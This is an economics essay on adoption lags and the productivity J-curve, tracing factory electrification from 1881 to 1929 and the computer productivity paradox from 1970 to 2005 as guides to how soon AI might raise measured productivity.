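# Adoption lags of general-purpose technologies and the productivity J-curve as guides to the future of AI

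## What a general-purpose technology is and how its effects are measured

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries come to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electric power and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence. Electric power and computers both took decades to raise measured productivity, which is roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment. Economists and forecasters use that record to judge how soon AI will change the economy, but reach very different answers.

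Economists use the term "productivity paradox" for the combination of heavy, visible use of a technology and weak measured productivity growth. Its best-known statement comes from Robert Solow, an MIT economist whose work underlies the modern measurement of growth. Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," in a review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, published in the New York Times Book Review on 12 July 1987. He said that Cohen and Zysman, "like everyone else", were somewhat embarrassed that what felt like a technological revolution had arrived together with a slowdown in productivity growth in every country, including Japan. He also quoted their partial answer, that any break with past growth would depend on how effectively firms used the new machines as well as on what the machines made possible. In 2000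 Solow told the New York Times that computers had finally turned up in the statistics, a remark that a reader posted on the website of the economist Yoram Bauman.

In February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, Fortune (2026) reported. He also found none in the profit margins of large listed companies outside the seven big technology firms. He said AI might follow a J-curve, in which the gains come late, but that it also might not. The economist Alex Imas writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a growing number of small-scale studies find that generative AI makes people more productive, but that the aggregate figures do not yet clearly reflect this.

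### The three criteria

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper, "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth?'", gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual definition, which has three criteria.

- Pervasiveness: the technology spreads to most sectors. Electric motors came to drive lathes, lifts and refrigerators.
- Improvement: the technology gets better over time and so, as Jovanovic and Rousseau put it in their restatement of the criteria, keeps lowering costs for its users. A dollar bought far more computing in 2000 than in 1980.
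- Further innovation: the technology makes other inventions possible. Aakash Kalyani, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave the reporter Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, the case of digital maps. In his telling, Google Maps briefly made a New York taxi licence one of the most valuable assets in the city, and within a few years Uber had wrecked the system that the licence protected.

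Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, thought that AI could qualify as a general-purpose technology and called machine learning "potentially pervasive". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three characteristics of such a technology. Adoption is high and growing, the core models are improving fast (they cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year), and firms are building new coding assistants, search tools and chips around them. But they also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so its pervasiveness is still partly a forecast, although its improvement can already be checked.

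The criteria do not determine how large a technology's effects will be or when they will arrive. Economists have disagreed about the size of information technology's effects, for example: Robert Gordon, known for his scepticism about digital technology, argued in 2000 that it did not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the two eras and found them similar. A technology can also meet all the criteria whether its gains take five years or fifty.

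### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

Measuring lags requires distinguishing four terms that people often use almost interchangeably. An invention is a new method, and an innovation is a usable product built on it. Adoption is one user's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the product's spread through the economy.

The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, illustrates the difference between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Werner von Siemens invented it in 1866. The innovations were the generators and motors that a business could order and expect to work. A mill owner adopted the technology by ordering them, and diffusion was the sum of thousands of such orders over the following decades. An invention can be dated, although people may dispute who came first. Diffusion is gradual and is tracked as a curve showing the share of possible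 users who have adopted the technology, so dating "widespread" use requires deciding what share is large enough.

Measured adoption also depends on what counts as use. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes a US National Bureau of Economic Research survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI to some degree, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. The share of firms using AI and the executives' own use both measure adoption, but the first makes AI look further along, so a forecaster's estimate of how far AI has spread depends partly on which measure they choose.

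Where people use a technology also affects whether its benefits appear in productivity statistics. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom told Yicai that people use AI more often outside work than at work, the reverse of the pattern with computers. A household that plans its holiday with a chatbot has adopted AI, but this use adds nothing to the output of the business sector, where statisticians look for productivity gains.

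### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Economists measure those gains in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. The link between them comes from growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into pieces:

output growth = (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth) + TFP growth

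The shares are the fractions of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. They serve as weights because, in a competitive market, what a firm pays for an input approximates what the input adds to output. Economists calculate TFP growth as whatever remains after the subtraction, because they do not observe it directly.

Real numbers make this less abstract. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a release of preliminary estimates, the output of private businesses outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital input grew 2.7%, labour input 1.1% and TFP 0.8%. Those growth rates imply a capital share of roughly 0.4, so the line reads:

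2.6 ≈ (0.4 × 2.7) + (0.6 × 1.1) + 0.8

The right-hand side comes to 2.54, and rounding accounts for the difference.

Subtracting the growth in hours worked from both sides leaves labour productivity growth on the left and three contributions on the right: more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, and TFP. For 2025 the Bureau puts these contributions at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, which do not quite sum to labour productivity growth of 2.2% because of rounding. A firm that buys each worker a better machine therefore raises labour productivity even if TFP does not change. Economists call this capital deepening. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) gives the example of a construction worker who trades a shovel for a mechanical excavator.

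Figures published in 2026 show American labour productivity growing much faster than TFP. Preliminary figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) put labour productivity 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) cites a San Francisco Fed estimate that TFP rose by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. That estimate also removes the effect of firms using their staff and machines more or less intensively than usual. The periods do not match exactly, but under the identity such a gap can only come from more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, or more intensive use of both.

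Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, whose brief Bove reports, see a parallel with the mid-1990s, when labour productivity also grew faster than TFP some years before the internet's full benefits appeared in the data. They stress that such turning points are usually obvious only in hindsight. The parallel may be real, but a boom in data centres could produce the same pattern without any firm having learnt to use AI well, because data centres are capital. A good year for labour productivity is therefore weak evidence that AI is yielding benefits, and Carollo and colleagues think that the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes older than generative AI.

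Generative AI's effect on productivity could also be real but too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation for several years. Earlier St. Louis Fed research, which Lichtenberg cites, estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024, or about half a percentage point a year. Labour productivity growth changed by more than that between 2024 and 2025 alone, falling 0.8 percentage points from 3.0% to 2.2%.

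### What the measures leave out

TFP is a residual, so it combines many influences. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms among them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat an old name for TFP, a "measure of our ignorance". Any error in measuring output or inputs also affects it.

Some critics think that the errors are large enough to hide AI's effect. Tim Worstall, in the Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI*, points to free services. Facebook once told him that a couple of hundred engineers worked on internet calls for Messenger and WhatsApp, a service that now reaches some four billion people. Official statistics count the engineers' hours but none of the output, so the free service registers as a fall in productivity. Serdar Ozkan, another St. Louis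 Fed economist, made the related argument to Lichtenberg that when AI makes some kind of output abundant, the price of that output falls and the gain disappears from the figures.

Ozkan's version needs qualifying because statisticians adjust output for price changes, so a lower price for the same marketing brochure should not by itself erase the measured gain. The gain is lost where the price index misses the fall in price, and it shrinks where people spend so little on the cheaper product that it has little weight in the total. Worstall's point is harder to dismiss logically, but the logic doesn't establish how large the effect is. In 2017, Chad Syverson examined whether such measurement errors could explain the productivity slowdown that preceded generative AI, and he found them important but probably too small to do so.

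The productivity J-curve comes from a different measurement error, the undercounting of investment. Firms that install a new technology also spend heavily on training, new processes and redesigned work. This spending builds lasting assets, but national accounts leave much of it out of investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building those assets and too high once the assets start adding to output.

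### Three meanings of "the lag"

The economic historian Paul David (1989) proposed the dynamo as a guide to the right time-frame for thinking about computers, and people have since used it for AI too. But "time-frame" could refer to any of at least three waits that follow the arrival of a new technology.

- Invention to first use: someone has to turn the method into a product that a customer can run.
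- First use to widespread use: this is diffusion, one adopter at a time.
- Widespread use to measured gain: firms own the technology and have yet to get much out of it that a statistician can see.

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given firm, industry or country. A late adopter's lag therefore includes the wait for a product and much of the time the technology takes to spread. A payoff lag is the time between adopting a technology and a measurable gain in productivity. Each firm's payoff lag starts when it adopts, so across an economy the two lags overlap, and early adopters see gains while others are still deciding whether to buy.

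Writers often switch between the time a technology takes to spread and the time it takes to produce measurable gains. Kalyani's figure of 20 to 30 years is for the spread of a technology across regions, occupations and firms. Bloom measures from a technology's arrival to its measured gains, and says that major technologies usually need more than ten years to have a substantial effect on the whole economy. Olaf Gersemann, quoted by Econlib (2007), uses "diffusion lag" for the entire period of decades before a technology shows up in overall productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a half-century pause in the British industrial revolution, but they are referring to stagnant wages. These numbers could all be correct because they measure different things.

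Much of the disagreement about AI comes from this confusion. One person sees that 70% of surveyed firms already use AI and concludes that the old delays have collapsed. Another sees that more than 80% of the executives in the same survey report no measurable effect on productivity or employment over three years, and concludes that nothing has changed since the dynamo. The optimist is talking about first use to widespread use and the sceptic about widespread use to measured gain, and they can both be right. (An hour and a half a week suggests that even the optimist's interval has some way to run.)

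The same division appears in accounts of the future. In a diffusion-first scenario, the speed of change depends more on how fast AI is adopted than on how fast AI research advances. Even a much better model would change an industry only as quickly as its firms adopted the model and reorganised around it.

A pace-first scenario is one in which the speed of AI capability progress sets the speed of change, so the date when AI systems become able to do a kind of work largely determines when that work is transformed.

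## Electric power in American factories, 1881 to 1929

The electrification of American factories is the standard example of a long delay between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and its measured gains. David (1990) dated Edison's central generating stations in New York and London to 1881. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery, and he estimated that their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations.

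These dates hold up well against *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which the energy analyst Warren Devine based largely on engineering journals of the period. Devine writes that Edison first sold electric power in 1882, a year later than David's date, and that a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. He puts electricity's share of factory drive at under 5% in 1899, just under 25% in 1909, a little over 53% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929.

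The shares include every machine powered by an electric motor, even those still driven through the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s, many factories that counted as fully electric looked almost exactly like steam-powered ones.

### From one engine to many motors

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and the countershafts to the machines, so the machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts whether or not that suited the work. All the shafting turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use. Estimates of the power it absorbed ranged from about a third to three quarters of the engine's output. When a shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped, and a broken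 engine could stop the entire factory.

The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, belted it to the same shafts and left everything else alone. Devine calls this electric line shaft drive. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver. The motors sat in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. Ordinary plants had less reason to switch. An engineer told the Franklin Institute in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small users, but that large plants still did better with their own steam engines.

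Group drive went further. The manufacturer divided the machines into groups and gave each group a short line shaft with its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, probably the first large example, used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. Managers could now stop one group while the others ran. They could also put shops where belts from a central shaft would hardly have reached, as the Keating Wheel Company did in 1897 with a Connecticut factory that had six wings at right angles to the main building. (*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unofficial interactive summary of David's 1990 article, uses "group drive" for motors added to existing shafting in general, which runs together two rather different factories.)

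Fuel savings gave factories little reason to buy group drive. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for generating power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a unit of output, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, usually mounted directly on it, and no shafting was needed. In the 1890s most engineers advised against this for all but the largest machines because it required much more motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all worked at full load together, so a shared motor needed only enough capacity for their average load plus a margin, while a separate motor had to handle its own machine's peak load. Total motor capacity under unit drive was therefore often five to seven times as large. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, thought it difficult to say which system was better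 without knowing all of a plant's operating conditions, although he believed that individual motors predominated in new installations by then.

### What unit drive made possible

Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have a lighter, cheaper roof. It also had less need for several storeys. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) explains that owners had stacked their floors to keep every machine close to the source of power. These buildings had to be reinforced to carry the machinery. Once power came by wire, an owner who had the land could build on one level.

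The bigger change was in the layout of the machines. Factories had mostly grouped machines by type. Unit drive let manufacturers place them in the order the work passed through them. Workers spent less time carrying half-finished parts, and firms needed smaller stocks of them. Overhead cranes could now reach any part of the plant. This mattered because, according to one engineer in 1895, loading and unloading a heavy piece often took longer than cutting it. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same floor area.

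With individual motors, a fault stopped only one machine, and the rest of the plant kept working during the repair. Firms could also add a department or a building without rehanging shafts. Belts had slipped under heavy loads, which slowed the machines and spoiled some of the work, but individual motors kept a fairly steady speed.

In 1901, F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on electric driving. He found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain may well have been smaller, because manufacturers who described their new equipment at engineering meetings were probably happier with it than most. Even a third of the reported gain would have far exceeded the saving on coal. Salesmen had promised lower coal bills, and manufacturers discovered the other benefits after they bought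 the equipment.

### Why the change took four decades

Engineers knew about the gains by 1901, some twenty years before unit drive became common, so ignorance can't explain much of the delay. David looked for reasons why well-informed owners would wait. Devine's history can be used to check most of the reasons that *The Dynamo & the Computer* attributes to David.

Old steam-powered factories were often still worth running. As an invented example, suppose a steam mill costs $90 to run for each batch of cloth, while a new electric mill would cost $70 to run plus $30 a batch to pay for the building and machines. The owner of the steam mill has already paid for it, so keeping it saves $10 a batch. Someone building a new mill must pay the $30 with either kind of power, so electricity is cheaper, at $100 a batch against $120 for steam. This explains why the best electric factories appeared first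 in industries where demand was booming, such as tobacco, fabricated metals and transport equipment, and elsewhere only as old buildings wore out. Devine saw the same pattern in the sales of power companies, which did much better with firms that were putting up new buildings than with firms that already generated their own electricity, few of which would write off working equipment early. Some older plants continued to turn line shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

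Duplicated equipment held down measured productivity in the factories that had adopted electric motors, but it didn't delay adoption. Firms that added motors in the 1900s and 1910s often left the old engines and belts in place as idle capacity, so their capital grew with no matching growth in output. Figures that Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick show that output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by 30% between 1899 and 1919, which is consistent with this effect. But it had also fallen by 30% between 1879 and 1899, when factories had very few motors, so duplication can explain only part of the later fall, and perhaps a small part.

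Rebuilding a factory around motors also took people who knew how to do it. Factory architects and electrical engineers learnt on the job, so experience grew only as fast as firms built new factories. David thought the structure of the building trade made this worse. It consisted of many small firms whose staff often left and took what they had learnt with them, so no firm could expect to profit much from learning first. Power companies supplied some of the missing expertise. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge.

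Devine describes machine design as a further bottleneck. Toolmakers had always designed lathes and drills for belts and pulleys, so bolting a motor to one gave only part of the benefit. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line for unit drive. A textbook published in 1928 still described the built-in motor as only a trend.

Finally, power had to become cheaper. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Steam turbines then allowed power companies to build much larger stations with lower costs, and by 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased power. *The Dynamo & the Computer* treats cheaper utility rates as decisive after 1914–17. Purchased power mattered most to small firms, many of which had rented shaft power along with floor space in a large building and could not have afforded a generating plant.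 Ristuccia and Solomou add that it saved capital. A factory with its own generator needs enough capacity for its own peak demand, while a power company can share capacity among customers whose peaks fall at different times. But cheap utility power does not explain how the change began, since the electric share of factory drive had already grown about fivefold in the decade to 1909.

### The surge of the 1920s

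Devine's figures show how abruptly American manufacturing changed after 1919. The last three rows are indexes in which 1879 equals 100.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of factory drive | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| Output per hour worked | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |
| Power capacity per unit of capital | 75 | 76 | 71 | 96 |

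Power capacity per unit of capital is indirect evidence of when unit drive spread. Nobody ever collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed their power, but unit drive needs several times the motor capacity of group drive, so its spread should push power capacity up relative to other capital. The ratio barely moved for thirty years before 1919 and then rose by more than a third in ten. Trade journals and textbooks point to the same date. (The electric share is a share of horsepower, so in the 1920s it probably overstates how many machines had gone over to electricity.)

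The table also allows a rough check on David's best-known statistic. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he found that TFP in manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in 1909–19. Rearranged, the growth-accounting formula makes TFP growth an average of the growth in output per hour and in output per unit of capital, weighted by the labour and capital shares. A capital share of 0.3, chosen for illustration, gives these annual percentages:

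1909–19: (0.7 × 1.1) + (0.3 × −1.9) ≈ 0.2

1919–29: (0.7 × 5.6) + (0.3 × 4.3) ≈ 5.2

The difference is 5 percentage points, and it stays between about 4.4 and 6.2 for any choice of shares. Kendrick's series is the usual one for this period, so this is more a check on the arithmetic than new evidence.

Output per hour and output per unit of capital rose together in American manufacturing after 1919, which was unusual. In the previous four decades, manufacturers had raised output per hour while output per unit of capital fell. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the reversal to a new kind of factory, built around the dynamo, that saved both fixed capital and labour. Another version of their work, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, puts TFP growth in manufacturing at under 1% a year for more than a quarter of a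 century, then at an average of 6% a year in 1919–29.

Unit drive and the surge came in the same decade, but this does not establish that one caused the other, so David compared industries. Those that installed more electric motor capacity tended to have a larger rise in TFP growth, and this relationship accounts statistically for about half of the 5-point acceleration. Researchers normally calculate such a figure by estimating the extra TFP growth associated with each additional unit of motor capacity, then multiplying by the growth in motor capacity across all of manufacturing.

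It is still a correlation. An industry with booming demand builds new factories, which get electric motors but also newer machinery of every other kind, longer production runs and a new layout. Fast growth could therefore raise both motor capacity and productivity even if the motors contributed little. David's account makes this more likely, because the growing industries electrify first. The estimate could also be too low, since continuous processing and longer shifts, which *The Dynamo & the Computer* counts in the other half of the acceleration, may themselves have depended on electricity. Comparing similar plants or counties that got cheap power at different times, for reasons unrelated to their prospects, would separate these possibilities better than comparing industries.

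Other changes affected every industry at once, so a comparison between industries would largely miss them. One was the United States' restriction of mass immigration, which made labour more expensive. In David and Wright's account, as Ristuccia and Solomou relay it, employers responded by hiring more selectively, training more and adopting modern methods of managing labour. David and Wright treat this as the second main cause of the rise in labour productivity in the 1920s.

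### Later tests

Ristuccia and Solomou put the start of the acceleration earlier than David did. They used a Kalman filter, a statistical method for separating a trend from temporary fluctuations, on American manufacturing output per hour from 1889 onwards. Trend growth sped up mainly between 1906 and 1924 and then stayed at the higher rate. Part of the 1920s boom was cyclical. Measured over complete long swings of the economy, growth in output per hour rose from about 1.3% a year in 1889–1906 to about 2.2% in 1906–29, a gain of roughly one percentage point. In Devine's table, the same measure rises by about 4.5 points between the 1910s and the 1920s. The size of the surge therefore depends heavily on the years compared, and David divided his two decades at 1919, just after a world war.

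An earlier start to the productivity gains is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had to wait for unit drive. In 1906 less than a quarter of factory drive was electric, and few machines had their own motors. Either group drive raised productivity more than David's account suggests, or something besides electricity was already raising it. In 2002 Ristuccia and Solomou leaned towards electricity, arguing that productivity growth accelerated in the United States before other countries because electricity spread faster in its factories.

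Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Britain, growth in manufacturing output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1870–1913 to 2.5% in 1929–37, and in Japan it rose from 0.9% in 1896–1927 to 3.1% in 1927–38. Ristuccia and Solomou found that both accelerations coincided with the spread of electricity. Germany, home of the electrical manufacturer Siemens, had no such acceleration. Its growth of 2.8% a year in 1925–38 was not statistically faster than in earlier good spells, such as 1902–13, when growth was 2.7%.

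Twelve years later the same economists had added France to the comparison and become more sceptical. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, conclude that electric power gave no generalised boost to productivity. In the working-paper version they describe gains that varied widely between economies and industries. If electricity reliably raised productivity once enough factories had it, the boost should have appeared in all five countries.

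A defender of David can fairly answer that the motor was never enough by itself, so countries that rebuilt fewer factories should have gained less. But this makes the American timetable harder to apply elsewhere. If the gains depended on a building boom, cheap utility power and restricted immigration all coming in the same decade, the forty years it took in the United States may not be typical of general-purpose technologies. David did not claim a fixed timetable, and he warned against taking the parallel with computers too literally. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he wrote that such transitions typically take decades and that productivity gains along the way are not assured, partly because firms spend resources on methods they later abandon.

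The same paper suggests caution about how far the surge spread beyond manufacturing. It cites estimates, adjusted for the changing quality of labour and capital, that TFP in the whole American economy grew by about 1.4% a year in both 1890–1929 and 1929–66. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s, but these longer periods show no lasting increase in growth for the economy as a whole.

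Researchers have also used patents to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. In *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, Moser and Nicholas (2004) studied patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s, using citations between patents as some indication of which inventions built on which. Petralia (2018) reports that they rejected the hypothesis that electricity met the criteria.

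This probably doesn't settle the matter. Nikola Tesla invented his alternating-current motor in 1888, so electrical patents from the 1920s mostly cover refinements of a mature technology. Much of what raised output in the factories Devine studied, such as moving a lathe to a better place on the floor, would never appear in a patent. Petralia notes that other researchers, also using patents, found signs of a general-purpose technology in the Cohen–Boyer method of recombining genes. He concludes that either no technology meets the criteria or the measures are unsuitable. Unsuitable measures seem the more likely explanation, because the patent evidence supports counting a laboratory technique as a general-purpose technology but rules out electricity.

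In *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Lo and Sutthiphisal studied inventions that applied electrical technology in other American industries in the late nineteenth century. They found that knowledge passing between industries had little influence on where those inventions arose. Electricity did prompt inventions in the industries that used it, but perhaps not because ideas spread from one industry to another.

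*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007), a direct reply to Moser and Nicholas from Sweden, argues that patents are the wrong tool for studying productivity. It instead uses cointegration analysis, which tests whether two quantities that drift over time keep a stable relationship. Electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy in the broad branches of Swedish industry that used electricity for several purposes. This is decent evidence that electricity had wide uses, but much weaker evidence about TFP, because energy was a small part of the cost of production.

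None of these studies disputes Devine's engineering history. Firms first attached motors to old shafts, but the larger gains came from rearranging the factory, which usually meant waiting for a new building. The adoption shares are also reliable. It is far less certain how much of the surge electricity caused. Half is a reasonable guess based on one comparison of industries, and the surge itself is smaller after adjusting for the business cycle.

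Most of the forty years were adoption lag. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations, factories had barely begun to use motors, and motors took another two decades to supply half of their power. The payoff lag in a plant designed around electric drive could be short, since manufacturers were already reporting large gains to Crocker in 1901.

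## Computers and the productivity paradox, 1970 to 2005

American businesses bought computers rapidly after 1970, but growth in output per hour fell by more than half and stayed low for over two decades. Growth picked up around 1995 and stayed higher for roughly ten years. The figures below are yearly averages for American business outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
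|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 3.1 |
| 1974–90 | 1.4 |
| 1991–95 | 1.6 |
| 1996–99 | 2.7 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 |

The figure for 1950–72 follows from comparisons that David published in 2000. The next three figures come from *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) by Oliner and Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, and the last is the official average. The boom continued after their data ended. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) puts growth at roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

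At 3.1% a year, output per hour doubles in about 23 years. At 1.4% it takes almost 50.

Economists usually date the slowdown in productivity growth from 1973, the year oil prices first jumped, but growth did not recover after the oil shocks and the recession of the early 1980s. Using statistics published in 1998, David found that it had fallen further, to 0.83% a year in 1988–96. Oliner and Sichel's figure for the early 1990s is higher, partly because it covers slightly different years and partly because a revision of the national accounts in October 1999 began to count business spending on software as investment, which added some growth that the earlier statistics had missed.

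TFP growth fell even more sharply, from 1.45% a year in 1929–66 to 0.04% in 1966–89, according to estimates by David and Moses Abramovitz, another economic historian. David (1990) wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that this baffled economists who had learnt to treat TFP growth as a measure of technical progress, because it had vanished just as microelectronics, fibre optics and biotechnology were arriving. He later pointed out that the same thing had happened in America from the 1830s to the 1880s, when firms adopted new machinery rapidly but TFP grew little, and most of the growth in output per hour came from giving each worker more capital.

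The paradox raises two questions that people often treat as one: why productivity growth slowed, and why computers did so little to offset the slowdown.

### Too few computers to matter

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, Oliner and Sichel (1994) asked how much computers could plausibly have added to growth. In growth accounting, the contribution of computers is their share of total income multiplied by the growth rate of their stock. If computers account for 1% of income and their stock grows by 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. With a 3% share and 30% growth, they add 0.9 points.

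Firms that own their computers pay no rent for them, so Oliner and Sichel had to estimate the income share from what the rent would have been. Between 1970 and 1992, computing equipment lost about 24% of its value each year, mainly because better machines kept appearing. To cover that loss and earn the same 12% return as other capital, a firm needed about $37 a year from every $100 of computers, compared with about $15 from every $100 of other equipment and buildings.

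Even at that high rent, computers accounted for an average of 0.6% of business income, because firms had so few of them. As late as 1993, they made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings. The stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year, so they contributed about 0.16 percentage points of the 2.77% annual growth in output. The slowdown of the early 1970s had reduced annual growth by about 1.5 points.

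Oliner and Sichel then checked whether computers might be much more productive than this method assumes. Paul Romer's early work on growth suggested that firms learn so much from each other's investment that capital's true weight could be as high as 1.0, instead of its income share of about 0.3. Using that extreme value raised the contribution of computers to 0.32 points. They also used Alan Krueger's finding that people who used computers at work earned 10 to 15% more than others. They treated the full 15% as extra output and multiplied it by the 12.8-point rise in the share of workers using computers between 1984 and 1989, which gave 0.38 points a year. Adding software and computer staff roughly doubled the original estimate, but none of these figures comes close to 1.5 points.

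This is a convincing answer to Solow. But Oliner and Sichel also expected computers to remain a small share of capital, and concluded that fast-growing purchases alone would probably not produce a big pickup in growth during the 1990s. That forecast soon failed. Investment in computers, adjusted for quality, more than quadrupled after 1995, and by 2000 the same two economists, using almost the same method, had concluded that information technology was largely responsible for the revival. Their figures for hardware were:

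1991–95: 1.4% × 17.5% ≈ 0.24 points a year

1996–99: 1.8% × 36.0% ≈ 0.65 points a year

(They report 0.62 for the later period because they add up the contributions year by year.) Including software and communication equipment, information technology contributed a total of 0.54 points in the early 1990s and 1.08 in the late 1990s.

The income share of hardware rose only modestly between the two periods. Hardware's contribution to growth increased mostly because the stock grew twice as fast, as firms suddenly bought many more computers rather than accumulating them slowly. Growth accounting can measure the effect of such a boom but can't predict one.

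The method also assumes that firms earn the same net return on computers as on their other assets, so it estimates what computers contributed if firms bought them sensibly. Other assumptions produce very different estimates. Karl Whelan, also at the Federal Reserve Board, assumed that old machines stay fully productive until firms scrap them, and put hardware's contribution in 1996–98 at 0.82 points a year. His colleague Michael Kiley allowed for the disruption of installing new systems and got −0.27 points for 1985–98. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley overstated the start-up costs. His model implies that spending on support and training falls sharply after the investment boom, but they argued that even mature systems need constant attention.

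David accepted that computers' small share could explain why they had added little to growth, but he thought it did not explain the collapse in TFP growth. He was right, because the slowdown would still need a cause if nobody had invented the computer.

### Reorganising the firm

Studies of individual firms gave much more favourable results than the national statistics. In 1993 Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt estimated that 367 large American firms earned 81 cents a year on each dollar of computers, more than double the 37 cents that Oliner and Sichel thought computers needed to earn. The plausible range was wide, from about 40 to 120 cents. Still, if the typical return was anywhere near 81 cents, firms should have been buying far more computers than they were.

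One explanation is that these firms had also paid to train staff and redesign work. If researchers count the extra output but leave out those costs, the computers seem to earn an enormous return. David reports that in later research, most of the excess return disappeared once economists allowed for skilled staff, training programmes and company reorganisations. In a study of French manufacturers, Nathalie Greenan and Jacques Mairesse found that allowing for workforce quality was enough to remove it.

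In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt tested how computers' effect on productivity changes over time, using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared the growth of each firm's computer stock with its productivity growth, first over one year and then over longer intervals. Computers contributed about as much as they cost over one year, and up to five times as much over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt interpret this to mean that firms get an ordinary return at first and a much larger one as they finish reorganising.

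Poor data could also make the return on computers appear larger over seven years than over one, even if nobody has reorganised anything. Records of a firm's computer stock contain errors, and over a single year those errors can be large compared with the real change, which pushes the estimated return towards zero. Over seven years the real change is much bigger, so the errors matter less. Successful firms may also expand and buy computers at the same time. The 2003 result therefore fits the reorganisation explanation well but doesn't prove it.

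In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt combined data on computers in about 300 large American firms with a survey of how those firms organised work, including their use of teams and how much employees could decide for themselves. Computers, decentralised decisions and skilled workers tended to occur together, and computers were associated with higher productivity mainly in firms that also had the other two. The survey recorded each firm's organisation only once, in the mid-1990s, so it could not show whether firms bought computers, then reorganised, and then became more productive.

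In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared British workplaces owned by American multinationals with those owned by British companies or by multinationals from other countries, using data from 1995 to 2003. All the workplaces operated under the same laws and could buy the same equipment, but the American-owned ones got more output from their computers. The difference was largest in the industries behind the American productivity boom.

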